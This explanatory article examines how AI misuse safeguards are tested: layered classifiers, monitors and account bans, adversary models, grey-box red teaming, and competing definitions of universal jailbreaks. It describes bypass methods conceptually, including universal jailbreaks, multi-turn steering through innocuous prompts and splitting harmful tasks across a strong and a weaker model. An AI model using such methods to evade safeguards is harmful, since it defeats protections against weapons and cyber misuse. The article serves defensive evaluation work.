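# Measuring how well AI misuse safeguards hold up under adversarial testing

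## What are misuse safeguards, and what does testing them involve?

Misuse safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop people from obtaining harmful information or actions from an AI system. They include training a model to refuse certain requests and banning the accounts of people who keep making them. Developers of the most capable models rely on them mainly to prevent biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

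A red team (people, automated systems or both) tests safeguards by trying to get a protected system to give help that it should withhold. Any input or technique that works is called a jailbreak, or bypass. The testers record how often they succeed and how much effort it takes. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that runs such tests, argued in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* that clear problem statements and evaluations have driven progress elsewhere in machine learning and should do the same for safeguards. The problem is hard to state clearly, though, because the target is rarely a single model.

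### One request on its way through a deployed system

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help troubleshoot a failing experiment with a respiratory virus. Either a vaccine researcher or a person trying to make a weapon might ask this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the models Sol, Terra and Luna, gives this kind of request as an example of the "dual-use" help that the company restricts for ordinary users. It also describes most of what would happen to the request. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) supply some of the missing details by describing a hypothetical developer whose safeguards resemble those they expect leading companies to use.

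The first safeguard is checking who the user is. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer checks identities at sign-up, mostly so that a person who loses one account cannot easily open another. OpenAI also uses identity to widen access. Organisations that pass its vetting can join a biology research programme and get answers that the public cannot. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous categories of help. The user in our example does not belong to one of these organisations.

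In the hypothetical system, an input classifier then checks every request, immediately rejects the harmful ones and logs each incident. OpenAI's version has two tiers. A fast "topical" classifier decides only whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, the system passes the material to a slower monitor called the "safety reasoner". OpenAI trained this model to sort responses into a taxonomy of threats and block those above the policy threshold.

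The next safeguard is the model itself, which OpenAI has trained to decline such requests. OpenAI does this training separately from that of its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two, so that a wording that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

Sol and Terra, but not Luna, also have activation classifiers, which track the numerical patterns inside the network as it produces text. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses its output to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Other monitors check the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The AI Security Institute found such monitors much more reliable on GPT-5.6 Sol than monitors that saw only the model's actions, although it was testing for misbehaviour by the model, not by its users.

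Safeguards also check the model's answer. Clymer and colleagues use an output classifier that evaluates the request and response together, because a paragraph that seems harmless alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. OpenAI uses its safety reasoner for this check.

Checks continue after an answer reaches the user. OpenAI's automated systems look across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. An account that crosses a set risk level can go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then monitor the account more closely, tighten the blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, cut off the sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. In the hypothetical system, a reviewer who finds the record egregious enough reports the user to the authorities.

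Together, these layers make up the safeguard stack. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that when one safeguard fails, another may still work. It also warns that monitoring has substantial limitations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses the military term "defence in depth" for layering safeguards throughout a model's life, from sandboxes during research to blocking and monitoring after release.

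A second reason to layer safeguards is that an attacker may need many exchanges with the model. OpenAI says it worries less about a single biology answer getting past a single layer, because it expects that a person building a weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Each step is another chance to refuse, block or ban. For cyber operations, the company puts the number of exchanges at dozens to hundreds. If OpenAI is right, layered safeguards can miss some harmful requests and still stop the attacker. Most of that advantage disappears if one bypass works at every step, which is why testers care so much about universal jailbreaks, techniques that an attacker can reuse across most or all harmful requests in a domain.

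### Why a refusal score does not describe the system

Many published safety scores cover only one of these layers. In OpenAI's jailbreak benchmark, for example, simulated attackers probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation. OpenAI says it runs this test on the model without the full production safeguards, and that the test measures "one layer of robustness". GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on that benchmark. This result reflects the model's training and doesn't show what would happen to the virus question once classifiers, monitors and account reviews are added.

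A drop in the share of safe responses from the model alone doesn't necessarily mean that the whole product has become less safe. In OpenAI's biology tests, that share fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the most severe prompts, and from 92.6% to 91.1% on dual-use prompts. OpenAI calls this a slight regression. Over the same interval, the model became much less prone to refuse harmless biology questions, handling 98.9% of them properly, up from 91.7%. OpenAI also added the activation classifiers, so the new product could easily be at least as safe as the old one.

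OpenAI's automated red teaming used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 (a type of AI chip) to search for universal jailbreaks. The company then tried the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many tasks an attacker could complete.

| Condition | Share of CyberGym tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
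| With the jailbreak, full safeguards, early in testing | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, full safeguards, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbroken model kept almost all of its ability when blocking was turned off. Its own refusal training stopped almost nothing, and any protection came from the layers around it. Strong safeguards can therefore surround a model that is easy to jailbreak. This is somewhat fragile, because an attacker who got past the outer layers would meet very little resistance from the model itself. That is a good reason to keep testing the model without those layers, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a measurement of the whole product.

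The 0% figure applies to only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about and had worked to stop. In the same period, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its own testing, often within hours. The institute had grey-box access, meaning more information than the public gets. It could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in.

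Combining scores for individual safeguards can give a misleading estimate of how well they work together. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system catches 94.8% of the material it should catch on a deliberately hard biology test. The model alone gives an unsafe response to 5.7% of severe prompts, so multiplying the two failure rates (5.7% of 5.2%) suggests that about 0.3% of severe prompts would get through both. But the two figures come from different sets of prompts, and the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that they tend to fail together. When requests stated their aim only indirectly, seven publicly documented monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the model refused as one that it answered. Those were not OpenAI's monitors, and a company that trains its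 layers separately may do better, but finding out requires testing the whole system.

Public comparisons between models have the same problem. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints, where a company's filters may be active, and runs open-weight models (those that anyone can download) locally with no safety classifiers. This fairly imitates what a motivated user would face in each case, but it means that one column of figures can mix results for models with any filters around them and results for models alone. Anthropic raised a related complaint in a paper of 13 November 2026, arguing that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As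 AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Even "the deployed system" can be too vague, because safeguards vary by model and account type. Luna lacks a safeguard layer that Sol and Terra have, and vetted biologists face different blocking rules from the public. A test result is clear only if it is reported with the model, the account type and the active safeguards.

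### How safeguards became part of the release decision

Safeguards and their testing matter little for a model too weak to help with serious misuse, such as building a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind applies this idea. The developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which serious misuse becomes possible, and ties them to scores on a suite of test tasks. If the model scores below those levels without any safeguards, the developer can argue that it is not capable enough to enable serious misuse.

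Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to give dangerous help. Clymer and colleagues begin their example at this point, after tests have shown that the assistant without safeguards would give meaningful help towards large-scale harm. The developer now has to claim that bad actors cannot get this help, or can get so little of it, with so much difficulty, that the remaining risk is no greater than that of a less capable model with no safeguards.

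The two claims need different evidence. A capability test sets a model a fixed list of tasks and counts the successes. In a safeguard test, an opponent tries to get past the safeguards, and the result depends on how skilled, patient and well informed that opponent is. Shah and colleagues note that success and failure are therefore not equally conclusive. If the developer's own testers extract dangerous help (or a harmless stand-in for it), the safeguards need strengthening. If the testers fail, outsiders might still succeed, because they may put in far more effort.

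This became a practical matter for the large developers in 2025, when Anthropic activated the stronger protections that its policy calls ASL-3 and OpenAI wrote that its models were close to its "High" risk level. In biology and chemistry, High means that a model could help novices create or use known threats. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. It released GPT-5.6 as High in both domains. Two months later it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the top level, "Critical", in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, and the company strengthened its protections accordingly. Because Astra has these capabilities,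 the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards, and therefore on how well they have been tested.

### The five steps of an evaluation

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lays out an order of work for developers in this position.

1. State the requirement. The developer turns a rule into a claim that a test could prove false, and ideally names the attackers it has in mind. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks, for instance, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
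2. Describe the safeguards. The Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which work on people who already have access, from access safeguards, which keep people out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective. A classifier that blocks the virus question, an identity check and a daily update against newly found jailbreaks would be one of each.
3. Gather evidence, partly through outsiders. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the GPT-5.6 safeguards for more than a month, for example.
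4. Plan reassessment after deployment, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. OpenAI has committed to running automated red teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use.
5. Justify sufficiency. The developer combines the evidence and the plan into an argument that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it. OpenAI wrote an internal report of this kind for its Safety Advisory Group and published a summary; a fuller form is the safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated level.

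The first step matters because no one can judge whether 10.0% on CyberGym is tolerable until the developer has said what the safeguards must prevent, and for whom. The principles do not set a pass mark. In a later post introducing the work of Clymer and colleagues, the AI Security Institute said that a key challenge was deciding which metrics to use and what thresholds to set on them for a given level of risk.

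The Institute also deliberately excludes theft of the model itself. The classifiers and account reviews don't apply to someone running a stolen copy, and preventing theft is a job for ordinary computer security.

### Misuse and prompt injection

Stating the requirement also means identifying the adversary. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately directing the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, so the adversary is the user. In prompt injection, at least in its usual sense, the adversary is a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and when the user's AI assistant opens it during an ordinary task, the hidden text steers the assistant away from what the user asked for.

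Malicious use and prompt injection both involve text that gets a model to do what it should not, but they need quite different defences. Identity checks and bans help against a malicious user but are nearly useless against an injection, because the account belongs to an innocent person and the attacker may not have an account at all.

OpenAI therefore scores prompt injection separately from misuse. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 against known attacks that arrive through connected services and 0.910 against attacks through search and function calls. Neither score measures whether someone planning a poisoning could get help with a toxin. However, OpenAI also uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the instructions that a system's operator has set, which is much closer to a jailbreak, so the surest way to tell what a score covers is to check whether the attack was in the user's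 own text or in someone else's.

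## Which attackers should a test assume?

In misuse, the adversary is the user, and users vary widely in persistence and resources. The virus question could come from someone who gives up after one refusal, or from someone who has saved money for a year, opened several accounts and will keep trying for months. Safeguards that stop the first person every time might almost never stop the second. A success rate therefore means little unless the testers say which kind of user they imitated.

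An adversary model is that description. Shah and colleagues treat it as part of threat modelling, in which a developer describes the likely attackers and their motives, then works out what the AI system would add to what they can already do. The parts that matter most for safeguards are:

- **Goal.** Some goals need far more help than others. A phishing email takes one answer, while making a pathogen could take months of guidance.
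- **Domain skill.** This is knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking. It also affects whether the attacker can tell a correct answer from a confident mistake.
- **Bypass skill.** A virologist may know nothing about jailbreaks, and plenty of people who are good at jailbreaks couldn't culture a virus.
- **Time and money.** These limit how long the attacker can search and what they can buy.
- **Number of accounts.** An attacker with one account can't afford a ban, but an attacker with fifty can.
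- **Access.** This covers what the attacker can see of the system and which of its services they can use.
- **Tolerance of being caught.** Bans and police reports deter only people who mind them.

| | Lone novice | Skilled criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Large-scale harm, for example with a known pathogen | Money | Espionage, coercion or disruption |
| Domain skill | Little or none | High in cyber, usually low in biology | High in several fields |
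| Bypass skill | Low, but can copy or buy | Moderate to high, and can hire | High, with its own researchers |
| Time | More than two weeks, perhaps months | As long as the work pays | Years |
| Money | Under $30,000 | Whatever the expected proceeds justify | Large, but not unlimited |
| Accounts | One or a few | Many, some of them stolen | Many, some behind front organisations |
| Access | Public products | Public products and stolen logins | The same, and possibly insiders |
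| Tolerance of being caught | Varies; an early arrest ends the plan | Accepts bans, avoids arrest | Accepts bans, may fear public exposure |

The novice's budget and minimum time come from Clymer and colleagues. OpenAI lists cybercrime groups and mid-tier states among its cyber adversaries but gives no budgets, so most of the other entries are rough judgements.

### What developers and researchers assume

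Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. They count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. These are working definitions for a hypothetical developer, but they determine practical details of the test, such as how much money the testers should have. Safeguards that hold up against this novice might not hold up against a wealthy group with a trained microbiologist, so the safety case needs a separate claim that the assistant doesn't add too much risk through anyone else. Clymer and colleagues support that claim with expert assessment of capability tests.

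For GPT-5.6, OpenAI largely kept the biology threat model it had set out for GPT-5 in 2025. That model includes a novice who gets help to acquire or make a known biological threat and use it, and an expert who gets direct help to create, modify and deploy one. OpenAI's formal High threshold covers only the novice, but specialists identified the expert as a further concern during the threat modelling. OpenAI expects both kinds of attacker to probe its AI model persistently.

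OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. This seems more plausible for a novice than for an expert, who could diagnose many failed experiments alone, might need only a few answers, and would know how to ask for them as a working scientist would. Safeguards that deter a novice over fifty exchanges may do much less against an expert who needs only five, which is a good reason to test the two separately.

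These threat models also assume that the attacker is slow. OpenAI claimed that if harmful help got past GPT-5's safeguards, the company could detect the misuse and respond before it led to severe harm. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to respond, but accept that this would be too long if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

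The cyber threat model has quite different attackers. In the safety document for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, OpenAI concentrated on sustained campaigns with custom tools and infrastructure, as distinct from opportunistic crime such as phishing and basic malware. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI prioritizes three outcomes: a break-in to industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It thinks that mid-tier states, cyber terrorists and criminal groups currently lack some of the skills, staff time, hardware or money to achieve these undetected.

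OpenAI also wants the GPT-5.6 safeguards to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets. These attackers are much more like the opportunistic criminals whom the earlier document set aside. A single "cyber" result could hide a large difference between attackers, since a safeguard that stops a lone hacker who tries for an afternoon might only delay a state.

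OpenAI argues that if every turn of a cyber operation needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would rise exponentially with the number of turns. Whether this is right depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of working and the operation takes 100 turns. An attacker who must start over after any failure would complete about one run in 38,000, while one who can retry the failed turn would need about 111 attempts in total. The exponential rise therefore comes from whatever forces the attacker to start over, such as a ban that ends the whole session. An attacker with many spare accounts and a way to resume the work could avoid much of it.

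### The person who finds the jailbreak

A safeguard that holds up against professional testers may still fail against novices, because one person can find a jailbreak and another can misuse it. Clymer and colleagues include a version of the inference from professionals to novices in their safety case, which requires individual testers to be more competent, on average, than individual novices. This comparison is reasonable for narrow bypasses, which an attacker must find anew for each request. It works much less well for universal jailbreaks, which Clymer and colleagues define as automatic or trivial for a person to apply, so a novice who gets hold of one needs hardly any bypass skill.

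Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that expert humans still routinely find attacks that work on the best models, and that examples are common on social media. Many of the people who post them presumably intend no harm, but people who do can copy their methods.

Sales are harder to assess. Clymer and colleagues suppose that novices could buy jailbreaks on the dark web, and their hypothetical developer buys any there that cost less than a novice might conceivably spend. This is a sensible precaution, but they assume that a useful market in jailbreaks for biological weapons exists. They give no data on prices, on how many jailbreaks are for sale or on how often they work.

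Attackers who share a jailbreak publicly also risk losing it, because the developer can read the same posts. The hypothetical developer updates its models against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, so a publicly posted method might stop working much sooner than one that a small group keeps to itself. Which jailbreaks a novice can use therefore depends on how many people are searching, how many of them share what they find, and how quickly the developer finds out.

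For this reason, a developer can't dismiss the universal jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 by arguing that most attackers are less skilled than the institute's staff. The developer can still ask whether outside experts without the institute's privileged access would have found them. In a biology test, the most realistic novice would have a beginner's knowledge of biology and the best jailbreak that $30,000 could buy.

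Clymer and colleagues come close to this in the tests they propose running after release, when testers may search the internet and black markets with a novice's resources. Before release, outsiders have not had a chance to attack the new system, so there may be few attacks to find or buy. The hired experts must therefore stand in for everyone who will search for attacks later, which is much harder than outperforming one novice.

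### How testers differ from real attackers

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states. At the next level, the attacker can only send inputs but sees the scores the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output. A member of the public using a commercial chatbot is usually at the lowest level.

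Grey-box access gives testers more than the public has but less than complete access. In safeguard testing, the extra information is often about the safeguards themselves. The four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 had this kind of access, as did the AI Security Institute, through a special connection from OpenAI that otherwise behaved like the product. The testers could see which layer caused a refusal and how close the request came to succeeding, which an ordinary user often can't tell, so they could search for attacks much more systematically.

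To compensate for the greater effort that real attackers may make, Shah and colleagues suggest giving red teamers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the thresholds at which the safeguards act. For example, a classifier might block only requests it rates as very likely to be harmful. If skilled testers still fail against this weaker version, the developer has some reason to trust the safeguards at their normal thresholds.

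Nobody has established how many months of outside effort a copy of the policy replaces, so it is hard to say how much confidence a developer should gain when testers who have one fail. Success is also harder to interpret than in an ordinary test, because when testers break a deliberately weakened system, the developer still has to check whether the attack works at the normal settings.

The design of the test can also give testers advantages. Clymer and colleagues let testers keep their accounts after behaviour that would have led to a ban, and add time to their score instead, because frequent bans would leave testers less time to search and make the results more erratic. Testers can also attempt the harmful requests in any order, starting with the easiest, and they learn how correct each submission is. A real novice needs particular answers at particular stages, and may discover that one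 is wrong only after a failed experiment.

All of these features make the test stricter than reality. But several others make it more lenient:

- **Legal limits.** A tester can't normally use stolen identities or break into someone else's account. Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate how much such illegal methods would help an attacker to avoid bans, which replaces a measurement with a judgement.
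- **Short contracts.** The private testing of GPT-5.6 began on 3 June 2026 and OpenAI published its results on 9 July. Attackers can keep searching for as long as the model remains available.
- **Weaker motives.** A tester may get bored, or own shares in the developer and prefer not to delay a launch. Clymer and colleagues recommend bonuses for success, no shares, and dropping contractors who do much worse than their peers.

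Testers' experience partly makes up for their short contracts. OpenAI has used many of the same organisations for several launches, so the testers already know its safeguards and can build on their earlier attacks. Even so, there is no agreed way to combine all these differences and determine whether a test was stricter than reality overall. Grey-box access alone doesn't make a test "conservative", because attackers can do many things that contractors can't.

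Testers should also have the same kinds of access that the product gives its customers. Shah and colleagues note that an attacker might use a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own version of a model, to weaken the model's safeguards. A red team that uses only the chat interface wouldn't test this route.

### Fixed lists of attacks

In a static test, the testers replay existing attacks, while in an adaptive test they change their approach based on how the system responds. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past a range of published defences, most of which had looked nearly unbreakable in their original tests.

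Fixed lists of attacks make a defence look stronger than it is because its developer can use them too. As Shah and colleagues explain, a common way to strengthen a model is to search for attacks that work and then train it to resist them. The model is therefore most likely to have been trained against the best-known attacks. A system could block all 500 attacks on a public list, for an attack success rate of 0%, and still fail against a small variation on one of them. A person attacking the system would try that variation, but a static test would not include it.

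Using an automated attack doesn't necessarily solve this. Nasr and colleagues criticise researchers who run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence they are testing. The program may generate new wordings, but the researchers haven't considered how that particular defence might fail.

OpenAI's CyberGym test of GPT-5.6 became static when OpenAI retried the same jailbreak on the strengthened safeguards. The AI Security Institute's testing stayed adaptive because its testers could respond to OpenAI's changes between rounds. OpenAI's jailbreak benchmark falls between the two, because its simulated attackers adapt but draw on strategies from the company's internal red teaming.

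Static tests are still useful because they are cheap to run, repeatable, and can quickly show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But their results are not an estimate of what a determined attacker would achieve.

Researchers also disagree about how powerful the adaptive attacker should be. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a few days of computing a barrier comparable to those that protect encrypted messages. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

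OpenAI's aim is more modest, but it makes sense for a deployed product if the attackers in question lack the money or time to find a working attack. The budget and time assumed in the adversary model therefore matter a lot. The aim makes less sense if one well-funded group can pay for the search and everyone else can copy the result.

### When the attacker changes models

An attacker who meets a refusal can take the request to another model, perhaps a weaker one that runs on their own computer without any classifiers. The safeguards then deny the attacker only the extra help that the first model would have given. That may be a serious loss if the weaker model often makes mistakes, but if it is almost as good, even perfect safeguards on the stronger model won't achieve much.

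An attacker can also combine a strong model with a weaker, less guarded one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes attackers who give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to the strong model and the easy but malicious parts to the weaker one. In its experiments, combinations of models produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The strong model doesn't have to produce anything harmful, so testers who grade its answers one at a time could give it a perfect score.

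Safeguards that look for suspicious patterns across an account may miss an attacker who asks the most revealing questions elsewhere. The account might contain only ordinary technical work, such as five harmless questions from a project that involved fifty.

Clymer and colleagues let their testers use other AI models and break requests into parts, as a novice could. But the testers must still assemble each answer from the guarded assistant's output, so they get no credit for parts that another model supplies. A fuller test would compare people who have both the guarded assistant and a weaker model with people who have only the weaker model, to measure how much the guarded assistant adds.

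Sometimes the developer switches a user to a less capable model or offers the option. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and with GPT-5.6, it offers users an easy way to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Shah and colleagues see a possible benefit in switching, because the developer can keep watching how a malicious user behaves. But they assume that the weaker model can't enable large-scale harm and that the user won't react to the change.

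A less capable model isn't necessarily harmless. OpenAI treats even Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models, as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Testers should therefore check the replacement model in each product by continuing after the switch and counting any harmful help it gives.

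## When does a bypass count as a failure of the safeguards?

Any safeguarded model will sometimes give an answer that its developer wanted to withhold, but people disagree about whether this counts as a failure. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* says this dispute recurs with every major release. Developers typically count only a complete, reliable bypass, while many security researchers count any restricted output, even if the method works only occasionally. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* supports the broader usage, defining a jailbreak as user input intended to get round safety constraints and elicit restricted behaviour, without requiring that it work more than once.

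Developers who worry about weapons mostly look for universal jailbreaks instead, but they don't all mean the same thing by "universal".

### Three definitions of a universal jailbreak

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and extracts highly detailed harmful information. To have something they could count in their bounty, they looked for a technique that got the model to answer all ten harmful queries on a fixed list, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) still uses a fixed list, now of biology questions. It distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which depend on the particular question or context.

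Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a function that turns any question into an input that gets the same response the question would get with unrestricted access. They don't specify a success rate or a list of questions.

The third definition comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. Each domain has 72 requests.

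| | Requests it must work on | Quality of the answers | Work per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, bounty | All ten on a list | At least half an unguarded model's detail | May be automated, need not be |
| Clymer and colleagues | Any question | Same as unrestricted access | Automatic or trivial |
| Timm and colleagues | More than 75% in one domain | Must satisfy three automated graders | Fixed prompts, no adaptation |

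The number of tries a judge allows per query can reverse the verdict. Suppose that a technique works on each query with a probability of 0.75, independently of the other queries and of earlier tries. With one try per query, it succeeds on all ten queries in a list only about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power), so a judge who requires all ten would almost always reject it. With two tries per query, it succeeds on all ten 52% of the time, and with five tries about 99% of the time, even though the technique and the safeguards haven't changed. Retrying takes a real attacker very little effort, unless failures lead to a ban.

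Failures probably aren't independent, though, because some questions are much easier to block than others. A technique might always work on eight of the ten queries and never on the other two. If it did as well on FAR.AI's requests, its 80% success rate would make it universal there, but it would never get through all ten queries, however many times it was retried. Read literally, Clymer and colleagues' definition would also exclude it, along with any technique that gets every question answered but makes the model slightly less competent.

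Some testers report a probability instead of declaring a failure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance of a break within one attempt. For chemical misuse, that chance was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If attempts were independent, fifteen of them would give a 59% chance of at least one break. A single break is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak, so this figure is weak evidence of whether the model has one.

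### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues start from what a non-expert would need to carry out a complex scientific process. They need reliably accurate information, because they usually can't check it themselves. The model must help with the vast majority of the separate questions on which they need guidance, and its answers must be detailed and specific, because general knowledge isn't enough to do the work. A universal jailbreak meets all of these conditions, while an isolated lapse provides only a small part of the guidance needed.

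The argument gives good reason to believe that a universal jailbreak would be enough to give a non-expert serious help. It is weaker support for the claim that anything less would not be enough, which a developer would need to establish to dismiss narrow bypasses.

Each premise has exceptions. A non-expert could ask the same question several times, or ask several models, and compare the answers. This check is weak because models can share mistakes, but it's better than nothing. The amount of detail needed also varies, since an expert might need only a hint.

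The premise about the vast majority of questions seems the most doubtful, because even a novice can find some steps in a textbook. A jailbreak matters if it unlocks the answers the attacker can't get elsewhere. Suppose nine of ten steps are in textbooks and the tenth is the obstacle. A jailbreak that unlocks only the tenth scores 10% and looks narrow, even though it supplies the missing step, while one that unlocks only the other nine scores 90% and gives the attacker almost nothing new.

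The result therefore depends heavily on the list of queries. Clymer and colleagues have threat-modelling experts write it, and their safety case includes a separate claim that the list is representative. FAR.AI had two outside experts rate whether each of its 180 more technical requests made scientific sense, was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and could be reworded innocently. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures have ordinary industrial uses. Timm and colleagues also chose realistic requests over worst cases. That suits a minimum standard, but such a list could easily leave out the hardest step of the worst attack.

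### When narrow bypasses are enough

In cyber misuse, a single answer may be enough to cause harm. Anthropic's draft severity scale from July 2026 acknowledges that one output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software, could require a response even if the technique used to get it is narrow or unreliable. Such an output can matter even though OpenAI expects a cyber operation to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges, because the attacker may be able to do the remaining steps alone or sell the flaw to someone who can.

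In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, then its newest public model, because of a dispute over a narrow bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

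Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model, and that applying such a standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was "minor" at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

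Anthropic was testing a complaint about its own product, so some caution about its results is sensible. If they are right, they are a good defence, but only because of what other models could do, not because the bypass was narrow. An equally narrow bypass that exposed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software would have been a serious failure.

Anthropic also classed the finding as minor because it affected only the "safety margin", probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. It makes sense not to count every bypass of over-cautious blocking as a failure. However, the developer decides where the margin ends, and outsiders can check its judgment only if they know the boundary beforehand. After the dispute, Anthropic published its detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block.

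In biology, the more serious worry is a patient attacker who collects narrow bypasses, each of which yields one answer. Suppose a project needs 50 answers and each bypass takes four hours to find. The attacker would finish in 200 hours, or about five working weeks. If a universal jailbreak took 300 hours to find, collecting narrow bypasses would be faster for one person, but the universal jailbreak would be far more useful to people who shared it.

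Clymer and colleagues have the best answer to this. For each tester, they plot the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards, rather than only looking for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak would appear as a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, while a collection of narrow bypasses would appear as a slow, steady climb. The developer then asks whether the attackers in question would spend that much time to get the forbidden help. By this standard, the safeguards fail if they would, whatever kind of bypass they use.

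Attackers can also get harmful content by asking questions that each look harmless. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes a technique from Microsoft's 2024 research that steers a model towards restricted content through a series of innocuous prompts, sometimes in fewer than ten exchanges. A grader who reads the whole conversation can catch this, because it ends in a restricted answer, but will probably miss an attacker who gets only harmless parts and combines them elsewhere. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded this route from FAR.AI's technical requests by dropping any request that someone could make harmless by rephrasing. This makes the grading cleaner, but a high score on these requests is no evidence that the safeguards can stop an attacker who asks only innocent questions.

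### How testers grade an answer

All of this assumes that testers can recognise a harmful answer. Looking for refusals isn't enough, because a model may open with a disclaimer and then give the whole procedure, or sound cooperative and produce nonsense. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *JADES* that graders who rely on such signals, or on one overall impression, often misread responses. They propose breaking the judgement into parts.

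A rubric is a checklist for grading answers. *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety, gives each prompt its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions. Sharma and colleagues had a model list the topics and phrases that a useful answer would contain, and an automated grader gave points for each match. In one example, the grader gave an answer in French 6 points out of 12, so translating the answer did not hide its content.

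Timm and colleagues explain their process in more detail:

1. They collect ten answers to each harmful request from a jailbroken open-weight model and discard those that don't comply.
2. The same model extracts the key information and merges it into one rubric, which separates harmful content from harmless background. Only the harmful part counts.
3. Three automated graders then score the tested system's answer from 0 to 1. One rates how fully it complies, another how well it addresses the original request, and another how much of the rubric's harmful content it contains.
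4. The answer counts as a success only if it reaches 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for content. The last bar is lower because the rubrics list more than any one useful answer would need.
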